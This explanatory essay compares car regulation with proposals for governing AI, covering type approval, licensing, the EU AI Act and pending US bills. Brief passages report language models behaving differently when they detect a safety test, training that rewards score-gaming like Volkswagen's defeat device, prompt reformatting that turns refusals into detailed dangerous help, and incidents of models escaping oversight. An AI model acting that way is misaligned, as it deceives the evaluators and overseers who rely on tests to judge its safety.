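# Road vehicle regulation as a model for governing AI: licences, registration, insurance, inspection, crash records and recalls

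## What rules govern cars and drivers, and why compare AI with them?

Road vehicle regulation controls how manufacturers build cars, who may drive them, how owners register and insure them, and what must happen after a crash or when a defect is found. Governments began introducing these rules piecemeal in the 1890s. Since 2023, company executives and legal scholars have proposed some of them as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Some want licences for powerful systems, while others want registration numbers for software that acts on its own, or compulsory insurance for the firms that build it. How sensible it is to apply a car rule to AI depends largely on the rule, because the rules bind different people and take effect at different times.

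### One car, from design to scrapyard

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new car, the car must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes and enforces these performance requirements. The manufacturer itself declares that the car complies, without an official approving the design, so lawyers call the system self-certification. James Owens, who ran NHTSA as its deputy administrator from 2019, acknowledges that the standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. The rest is covered by a general rule that no vehicle or component may present an unreasonable risk to safety.

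The buyer registers the car with a state motor vehicle department, which then has a record of the owner responsible for it. To drive it, the buyer needs a state licence and, nearly everywhere, liability insurance to pay for harm to others. Some states also inspect the car at intervals. If it crashes, the driver and the police report the crash to the state. If a safety defect comes to light, the manufacturer must report it, notify the owners and repair the car free of charge. Retiring the car mostly involves paperwork. Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* (1936) describes the state's law of the 1930s, under which an owner ended both the registration and the insurance policy by returning the plates with a written statement.

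| Rule | Who must comply | Who runs it in the US | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety standards | Manufacturer | NHTSA | Before sale |
| Registration | Owner | State | Before the car goes on the road; helps trace the owner afterwards |
| Driver's licence | Driver | State | Before driving; the state can withdraw it after offences |
| Liability insurance | Owner, and the insurer that issues the policy | State sets the duty, private insurers sell the cover | Bought before harm, pays after it |
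| Periodic inspection | Owner | States that choose to have it | Before harm |
| Crash reporting | Driver and police | State, with federal guidelines and money | After harm |
| Defect recall | Manufacturer | NHTSA | After sale, sometimes before anyone is hurt |

The federal government regulates vehicles and their equipment, while the states regulate the human driver and most other aspects of operating a vehicle. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a guidance document on self-driving cars, sets out this division for state legislators. The federal government cannot write the rules for drivers itself, because that constitutional power belongs to the states, but it can use funding to encourage the rules it wants. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes two methods: giving grants to states that adopt particular measures, such as graduated licences for teenagers, and withholding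 money from states that do not.

In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it, a system called type approval. An American carmaker needs no such permission, but it must declare that its cars comply with the rules and answer for that declaration if they do not.

### How the rules arrived

Registration and licensing came first, and the early licences had little to do with safety. In 1888 Karl Benz obtained what may have been the world's first driving permit. According to McLachlan (2022), in *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve*, it allowed his car onto the roads of Mannheim but certified little about the driver. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 required number plates, so that the authorities could find offenders who had driven off, and a driver's licence, which cost five shillings. Britain did not introduce a practical driving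 test until 1935, while France had a test from 1893. In 1901 New York passed the first state-wide vehicle registration law in the United States.

Massachusetts then made insurance compulsory. A commission there had declined to recommend this in the early 1920s, partly because its members thought it might increase the number of injuries, but the legislature passed a compulsory insurance law in 1925. Once the law took effect on 1 January 1927, the state's registrar could not register an ordinary private car without proof of cover for bodily injury, up to $5,000 for one person and $10,000 for one accident. The law also required insurers to pay an injured person who won in court, even if the policyholder had broken the terms of the policy. Consumer Watchdog's *History of Auto Insurance* describes the Massachusetts law as the first of its kind, and most states have since passed their own.

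Federal control of the car itself took another four decades. Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time* that safety efforts concentrated on the road and the driver until the 1960s. Ford advertised a car on its safety features in 1956, but it sold badly and the industry dropped the subject. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed vehicle design. Nader told a Senate subcommittee that drivers would keep making mistakes, and that a car built to protect them in a crash was a "second line of defense" more dependable than any attempt to perfect the driver. General Motors unintentionally helped his cause a great deal when the press discovered that it had hired private detectives to find material to discredit him. Its president had to apologise at a televised hearing. The vehicle safety bill passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 317 to 0.

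President Lyndon Johnson signed two acts on 9 September 1966 that established the division of labour that still holds. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act provided for federal standards for new vehicles, beginning with the 1968 models. The Highway Safety Act set up a national framework for state programmes, including driver education, licensing and inspection. About 50,000 people had died on American roads the year before. In his speech at the signing, Johnson listed the remedies then being proposed (better roads, safer cars, tougher licences, stricter judges) and concluded that "there is no one answer" (LBJ Library, *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety*, 1966).

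The physician William Haddon headed the two small agencies in the Department of Commerce that were to administer the acts. The agencies moved to the new Department of Transportation in April 1967, and officials soon called the pair the National Highway Safety Bureau. An act of 31 December 1970 gave the bureau its present name, NHTSA.

According to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), Congress wanted the federal auto safety agency mainly to write rules that would force manufacturers to develop safer technology, and added the power to oversee recalls "almost as an afterthought". The agency then lost six of the ten court cases that challenged its rules between 1968 and 1978, while judges treated its recalls favourably. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing new rules and was concentrating on recalls.

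Owens reports that road deaths fell from 4.74 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1970 to 1.1 in 2019, and credits safer vehicles along with changes in driving laws and social norms. Citing that fall as proof that vehicle regulation works calls for care, because Mashaw and Harfst report that NHTSA, in its own research, attributes much of the decline to factors other than safety technology. They also find no demonstrable effect of recalls on safety across the whole system. A government that wanted to copy only the useful rules would need to know which of the seven in the table helped, and the overall figure cannot show that.

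### The AI side

An AI model is a trained system stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how a language model works roughly like this: the model converts an input, such as a typed question, into numbers, adds and multiplies them a vast number of times, and converts the result back into text. Because the model is only numbers, anyone who has the weights can copy it and run it in many places at once.

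The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama family, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run these open-weight models without the developer's help.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. The deployer is the organisation that uses a model or agent in its own products or operations. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts; the word comes from the law of agency, which Kolt (2026) applies to AI agents. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a model that OpenAI sells access to. OpenAI is the developer and the travel company is the deployer. A customer who asks the agent for a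 cheap flight to Lisbon is its principal.

An AI developer resembles a car manufacturer, and a deployer is something like a fleet owner. The driver is harder to identify, since an AI booking agent is both the vehicle and whatever steers it, while the customer does little more than say what to book. AI systems are also harder to count than cars, because they can copy, split and merge, while a car remains one car until it is scrapped. *How to Count AIs* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is devoted to this problem.

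### Who makes the comparison, and for what

In May 2023 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for a federal agency that could license AI products much as regulators oversee cars and aircraft, according to Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (2023). That September he told a Senate subcommittee, "You can't drive a car until you get a license", and said a company should likewise have to pass through a gate before it releases a model or an application (Quartz, 2023). The remark mixes up two regimes, because a driver's licence certifies a person and Smith was describing approval for a product. Such approval is much closer to European type approval than to anything an American carmaker faces. At the same hearing, GeekWire reported, Smith also compared AI safeguards with the safety brakes in lifts.

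Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, argues for registration so that governments can see who is building powerful models and injured parties can find someone to sue. She draws mostly on examples other than cars. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) used companies, securities brokers and firms that handle nuclear materials as precedents. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) modelled the registration of agents on workers' identity documents and company registration. Her 2026 paper lists car registration alongside that of medical devices, pesticides and securities. The closest parallel is the proposal by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) for an agent identifier that works "like a license plate". The identifier means little by itself, but a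 registry can trace it to a responsible person.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the main advocate of requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. Under a rival scheme, governments would license private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to certify developers against set safety outcomes. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would be choosing their own auditors. He prefers insurance because insurers would have their own capital at stake when they judged the risk. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explicitly compares such insurance with motor insurance. Compulsory cover would guarantee victims some minimum compensation, and premiums that reward safe practice would make developers more careful, as discounts are supposed to do for drivers. The argument about care is the weaker of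 the two, because the Massachusetts commission feared that compulsory insurance would make drivers less careful.

Some writers use car regulation as one source among many. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of an article that builds a regulatory regime for AI agents from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers.

### Three different claims

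Someone who says that AI should be regulated like cars may mean that AI needs rules, that it needs some of the rules that govern cars, or that it needs all of them. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

The mildest claim drawn from the comparison is that AI needs binding rules of some sort, and the history of the car modestly supports it. When Congress acted in 1966, President Johnson admitted in his speech that nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft shoulders, drunk drivers or wandering deer caused more crashes. But he did know how many people had died, and legislators have no evidence that solid about the gravest dangers people fear from AI. Hadfield observes that governments know mostly what AI companies choose to tell them, and that eminent scientists disagree about whether the technology threatens humanity at all. Legislators are still trying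 to regulate it. By her count, they had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in American states by mid-2025, probably in many cases without thinking of cars.

Anyone who thinks AI needs the same kinds of rules as cars has to make the case for each rule separately. Safety standards are a hard case. By law, a NHTSA standard must meet a safety need, be practicable and come with objective, repeatable tests. Owens concludes from this that regulation has to wait until a technology is mature. Outsiders can at least test a car by buying one, crashing it and taking it apart. Hadfield's paper stresses how little of this carries over to the most advanced AI models, whose makers keep their methods secret and whose behaviour no established science can predict. Registration largely avoids the problem, since a government can record who is responsible for a model without first knowing how to test it.

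Vehicle law applies to particular designs, cars and drivers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes for the most advanced AI should cover large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or their uses. If they are right, many of the measures in the table would regulate the wrong thing when applied to AI.

None of Smith, Hadfield and Weil makes the most ambitious claim, that AI needs the whole set of rules. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly asked for registration with no other substantive duties for the time being, and Weil proposes insurance in place of licensed auditors. No one designed the rules for cars as a package either. New York began registering vehicles 65 years before Congress provided for federal safety standards, and Britain licensed drivers for 32 years before it began testing them.

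A rule borrowed from vehicle regulation may not work without the others. Massachusetts could enforce compulsory insurance cheaply because every owner already had to go to the registrar, who turned away those without proof of insurance. A legislature that required AI developers or deployers to carry insurance would need a similar point at which an official or a customer could refuse those without it.

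## Must a car be approved before sale, and should an AI model be?

American self-certification and European type approval differ less in practice than their names suggest. The diesel emissions scandal showed that advance approval can fail for years.

### Two routes to the showroom

In the United States, the manufacturer decides for itself whether a new car meets the federal safety standards. Each standard sets out a test and the result a car must achieve. In the frontal crash test, for example, a car with instrumented dummies in the front seats hits a rigid barrier, and the standard limits the forces on the head, chest and legs. The manufacturer need not run that exact test and may rely on simulations or tests of parts, provided it takes reasonable care. It then attaches a permanent label to the car declaring that it complies. NHTSA later buys a sample of new cars and pays laboratories to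 run the official tests on them. If a car fails, NHTSA investigates, and the manufacturer may have to recall the cars it has sold and pay a penalty.

In the European Union, the manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and sends it a file describing the design. A test laboratory designated by the authority, known as a technical service, tests sample vehicles or watches the manufacturer test them. The authority also checks that the factory can keep producing cars that match the samples. If the vehicles and factory pass, the authority issues a certificate, which every other member state must accept. The manufacturer then supplies each car with a statement that it matches the approved type, which the buyer normally needs to register the car.

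So the European system also relies a good deal on self-declaration. The manufacturer vouches for every car after the tested samples, pays for the tests, and can choose which country's authority to ask for approval.

Death rates don't show whether requiring approval before sale makes roads safer. The road death rate per head is more than twice as high in the US as in the EU, but Americans also drive more, and the two places have different speed limits, drink-driving laws and vehicles.

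### The car that recognised its test

The United States does require advance approval for one thing, exhaust emissions. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car. Volkswagen cheated to get these certificates for its diesel cars from the 2009 models onwards, and to get European approvals as well.

The official emissions test was a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software compared the car's steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure with the pattern of that test. When they matched, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put this software, known as a defeat device, in about 11 million cars worldwide.

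Researchers at West Virginia University, rather than an approval authority, found the effects of Volkswagen's emissions cheating when they drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software fix, but California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still far too high. The EPA and California then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained why its cars polluted more on the road than in official tests. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015.

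Approval failed in this case because the manufacturer could predict the test and its conditions. But regulators got the confession by withholding an approval, and an agency that could only check cars after sale would have had a weaker threat. The EU kept type approval and added American-style checks. It introduced on-road emissions tests in 2017, and since 2020 each member state has had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there the year before.

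A developer can produce something like a defeat device without meaning to. Training rewards a model for whatever raises its score, which may not be what the test was meant to measure. Researchers have also found that language models can often tell a safety test from ordinary use and sometimes behave differently in the test.

### What a crash test predicts

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that approval by testing would fail for AI even if every developer were honest. Regulators, they say, expect benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to do what crash tests do for cars. Engineers can use a crash test to predict the results of crashes they haven't staged. A car that withstands an impact at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, because the physical factors that matter are known to be speed, acceleration and the construction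 of the car. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of an input determine a language model's answer, so a good score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a good score on the next.

They tested this on 11 models. They took 160 dangerous requests, ten from each of 16 categories, from AIRBench, an existing safety benchmark in which a model scores well by refusing. They then put each request into 20 differently formatted versions of the instructions without changing its content, and had another model grade the 35,200 answers. Small changes, such as using capital letters instead of lower case, sometimes turned a refusal into detailed help. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by 20.

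The experiment shows that a single safety score can mislead, but it is weaker evidence for the broader argument. A five-point difference is eight requests out of 160, and some of it may come from chance or from the automatic grader. When the researchers compared formats in pairs, typically about a quarter of the pairs differed significantly. The models were also small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), so the experiment doesn't show whether the largest commercial models are steadier.

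Crash tests are a limited guide to how a car will perform in other kinds of crash. In the 1990s, American airbags powerful enough to protect an unbelted man in the official barrier test killed children and small adults in much slower crashes. NHTSA eventually attributed more than 290 deaths to them. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, tested seven small SUVs that had its top rating for a crash at the driver's front corner. Manufacturers had strengthened that side, which the institute already tested. When the institute crashed the cars at the passenger's front corner, only one did well enough for the top rating.

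A test can predict behaviour without a theory of causes. Regulators approve medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials on a suitable sample of patients give a fair idea of how other patients will respond. Someone testing an AI model could likewise draw requests at random from real use, vary the wording, keep the questions secret and report the spread of results along with the average. Stanovsky and colleagues' method, which uses 20 versions of every request, is a start.

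But sampling is severely limited when harm is rare. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 1,000, which would still allow 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use, and someone trying to misuse a model will search for wording that makes it fail.

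Tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If evaluators get a model to give real help with a biological weapon, they have shown that it can, whatever later tests find. If they can't, a more skilled evaluator still might. A regulator can therefore reasonably refuse to approve a model that fails a test, but should not treat a pass as proof of safety.

Stanovsky and colleagues would drop benchmark approval and regulate AI according to its use. In risky fields such as medical diagnosis, a human would have to oversee the system and auditors would examine its real outputs. Less risky products would carry warnings, as hazardous household substances do. This leaves a gap for general-purpose models, which have no single use, and for AI agents, which people adopt largely so they can stop overseeing each step.

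### Approval in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, uses the terms of European product law but relies heavily on self-declaration. It requires a conformity assessment before a provider may sell a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. For most of the uses on its list, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products. Under the postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

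General-purpose models need no approval under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025 their developers have had to document them and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later, including by ordering a model off the market. European carmakers must wait for a certificate before they sell a car, but developers of frontier models (the most capable at the time) may release them without approval and answer for them afterwards, much as American carmakers do.

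China comes closer to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. Although the process is formally a filing, in practice officials examine the service and can hold it back, so companies wait for their decision before launching.

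An official Chinese technical standard requires a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. Stanovsky and colleagues distrust fixed scores of this sort, and the company itself holds the question bank. The standard is also largely aimed at political content, and the filing duty does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Chinese system shows that a government can hold back releases on a large scale, but it is weak evidence that doing so prevents catastrophes.

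### From voluntary review to four proposals in Washington

American interest in licensing AI models has faded. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above some level of capability and be able to revoke licences. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created such an office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government then became more worried about overregulation, and the remaining agreement was on having developers write and publish their own safety plans.

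Voluntary arrangements replaced licensing. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days, but it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. At the end of that month, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies set dates and promised to hire outside safety auditors by the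 31st, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

American carmakers certify their own cars against a standard that the government wrote, and they face penalties if the declaration is false. AI companies have no such standard to meet, so what they do is not self-certification in that sense. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies make this complaint in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They ask for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

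By September 2026, senators were negotiating over a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals now before Congress that contain a blocking power. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. A fourth proposal, which Anthropic had circulated privately, became public in October, but none of the four is law.

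The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three bills in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan revised it in November without Obernolte's formal support. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks before or at release, but they don't need permission to release it. The biggest developers must also hire a licensed private verifier, which judges whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, because a model helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime without meaningful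 human oversight, or escaped human control. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

If a verifier concludes that such a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. The Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew the order and must justify the order at any hearing. This is quite close to American car regulation, in which the maker decides and the agency can intervene later. But American car regulation also has binding federal standards, which Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill still lacks.

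Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the closest proposal to type approval, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would test the models, much as technical services test vehicles for European carmakers. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary review has more force in practice than its legal text gives it.

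The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies use them, even internally. The government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could also require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object to its timetable, under which the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once while most other measures would wait 18 months.

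Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for intervention. *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and says the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model. The department would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today.

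| Proposal | Who decides on release | On what test | Power to block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with private verifiers watching the largest firms | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary may suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent (45 or 90 days in the July text) |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator | Evaluations by private verifiers | No release without approval |
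| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The developer, if the model meets the standards and the Secretary does not object | Government standards, with government evaluators | Commerce Secretary may block release or issue emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department must persuade a court |

Requiring approval before sale makes sense for cars, because a prototype on a private track endangers few people outside the company. An AI model can do harm before anyone sells it. The ARI letter refers to recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight, and complains that companies have not been open about loss of control over unreleased models. Approval at public release would come too late to prevent harm from unreleased models, which is a good reason for the SAFE draft to include testing before internal use as well. Updates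 after release are also a problem. A carmaker changes a design every few years, but a developer may alter a model every few weeks, and someone has to decide which changes need a new assessment. The July FRONTIER text leaves that decision to the regulator, who would have 180 days to write the criteria.

### The case against licensing

Critics objected in 2023 that the companies asking for licences were the ones best able to afford them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of leading AI companies of seeking to capture their regulators. The costs of a licence do hurt a newcomer more than an established firm, but legislators can limit the damage. The July FRONTIER text reserves its main duties for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and the duty to hire a verifier for those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenues above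 $5 billion.

European car law similarly has lighter rules for car models that sell no more than 1,500 a year in the EU. This is safe because so few of the cars exist. A small AI developer's model can reach millions of users within days, so exempting small developers is riskier than exempting small carmakers. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model may in time fall below a threshold based on computing power, yet the July text allows the regulator only to raise the thresholds.

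Licensing is even harder to apply to open-weight models. An authority that withdraws a car's approval can stop further sales and registrations, but once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may hold copies that withdrawing a licence would not affect. A developer abroad may never have applied for a licence, and anyone can download its model over the internet. Some people conclude that licensing would hobble American open-weight developers without removing the danger. That argument is persuasive if an equally capable foreign model is already available. If none is, the spread of copies is a reason to require a licence, because only a check before release can prevent it.

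The objection about state expertise seems to me the most serious for any law that makes developers wait. -->

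## How does driver licensing work, and who would hold a licence for AI?

Approving a car's design leaves open who may drive it. A driving licence settles that for one named person, whom the state has examined and can later restrict or punish. With AI, the licence could go to the person who uses the system or to the system itself. (The developer licences that Smith and Altman asked for in 2023 are a form of product approval.)

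### What a driver has to do

British rules are fairly typical. A learner can start driving a car at 17, with a provisional licence and an experienced driver in the next seat. Learners must be able to read a number plate from 20 metres, and must tell the licensing agency about conditions such as epilepsy that could make their driving dangerous. In the theory test, they must answer at least 43 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly, then watch video clips and click when they see a hazard develop. In the practical test, an examiner watches the learner drive on ordinary roads for about 40 minutes. The learner fails for making one serious mistake or more than 15 minor ones.

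Passing the driving test qualifies someone to drive one class of vehicle. Driving a heavy lorry or a bus requires further tests and stricter medical standards. Drivers collect penalty points for offences, and 12 points within three years normally mean a ban of at least six months. New drivers who reach six points in their first two years lose their licence and must pass the theory and practical tests again. Drivers who avoid these penalties never have to retake the tests. From the age of 70, drivers must renew their licence every three years, but they mostly do so by declaring that they are still fit to drive.

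Penalty points deter bad driving, at least for a while. In 2012, José Castillo-Manzano and Mercedes Castro-Nuño pooled studies from around the world and found that new points systems cut crashes, injuries and deaths by 15 to 20%. Most of the effect wore off within 18 months, perhaps because drivers learned how rarely the police caught offenders.

### Lifting the limits in stages

Drivers crash most in the months after they pass the test. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State*, cite research that attributes 75% of young novices' crashes to their own errors, particularly in noticing hazards and reacting to them. Graduated licensing lets novices gain experience in lower-risk conditions. A learner first drives only under supervision, then alone with restrictions (typically on driving late at night or carrying young passengers), and finally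 without restrictions. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and most American states have followed. Queensland has one of the stricter schemes. It has required 100 hours of supervised driving since 2007, and it bars new drivers from high-powered cars, according to *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018).

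Graduated licensing has better evidence behind it than most other parts of driver licensing, though nobody has run a randomised trial of it. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, covers two reviews of graduated licensing. The larger, by Russell and colleagues in 2011, included 34 observational studies from four countries and found fewer crashes among teenage drivers. Crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year. According to the overview, the other review, from 1999, included only seven studies and found no reduction.

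A before-and-after comparison can easily overstate the benefit of graduated licensing. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reports that after an American graduated licensing law of 2007, crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17 and by 25% among those aged 18 to 20. But they also fell by 15% among drivers aged 25 to 29, whom such laws barely affect. If crashes in the two younger groups would have fallen by 15% without the law, the law accounts for a further drop of about 26% among drivers aged 16 and 17 and only about 12% among those aged 18 to 20.

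Some of that reduction comes from teenagers driving less, and the risk may partly return when they start. Scott Masten and colleagues reported in 2011 that American states with strict schemes had 26% fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers than states with none, but 12% more involving 18-year-olds. For ages 16 to 19 together, they found no clear difference. So the restrictions protect people while they apply, but it is less certain that they produce better drivers.

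There is even less evidence that driver education reduces crashes. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, another review of reviews, includes one that covered nine studies of driver education in American high schools and found no convincing evidence that it reduced crashes. Retraining older drivers made them somewhat more aware of the road and changed how they drove, but they crashed about as often. Compulsory preparation may help people pass the test. Walshe, Romer and colleagues' *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (2022) followed 136,643 people. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to train and go through the licensing stages, did better in the licence examination than applicants aged 18 to 24, who did not have to. The two groups also differ in other ways, including how early they wanted to drive.

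### A licence for the user

Under one scheme for an "AI driver's licence", anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would first have to take a course of roughly five to twelve hours on safe and ethical use, and pass an exam. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, and independent organisations would issue the licences, probably through cheap online courses. Deployers would have to check that their customers held a licence, and governments would audit both the issuers and the deployers. The scheme would have only one class of licence, because kinds of AI model change too fast for separate classes, like those for cars and lorries, to last. It would not require background checks, so that getting a licence stayed quick and cheap.

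The evidence from driving schools gives little reason to expect much from such a course. It might prevent some careless mistakes, such as a clerk pasting confidential files into a chatbot. But the scheme is meant mainly to prevent misuse, and someone planning a fraud or a cyberattack can complete an online course too. A background check would address misuse more directly, but the scheme doesn't include one.

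The licence would also have an odd scope. It would apply to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, so a recruiter who screens job applicants with AI would need one, while someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen might not. The scheme's supporters acknowledge that licensing users does nothing about models that behave dangerously even when people use them carefully.

More broadly, critics argue that any licence ultimately rests on the threat of force, and that officials would fill the exam with whatever a committee and its lobbyists preferred. They add that established companies could use the requirement against competitors, and that an international regulator would give China and Russia a say in which software an American may run. The point about force applies equally to driving licences, which few people want to abolish. The worry about the exam is more serious,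 because a driving examiner can see whether a learner stops at a red light, but there is no comparable agreement on what a competent user of AI does. The scheme would also depend on deployers to check licences, and no deployer would be there to check someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

Developers already restrict some of their most capable models to users they have vetted. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before they could use certain advanced models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security workers abilities that it limits for other users. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected companies and maintainers of important software.

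These programmes check users' identity and purpose but mostly don't test their skill. That suits the problem better than requiring a course would, since dangerous users are often skilled. A developer can also monitor how people use its model and cut off an account within minutes, while a licensing agency learns of bad driving only after a police stop or a crash. However, the developer makes the rules and hears any appeal. Its ban also covers only its own services, so a user it turns away can try another developer, whereas a driving ban applies on every public road in the country.

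### A licence for the AI

Medicine has the most developed proposals for licensing an AI system itself, because every doctor already needs a licence. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published one in the journal *JAMA* in April 2026, and Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to do at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, much as a newly qualified doctor does, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it performed adequately over a set number of patients, it would receive a licence for particular tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but leave prescribing to a clinician. The licence would last a year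 or two, with monitoring throughout.

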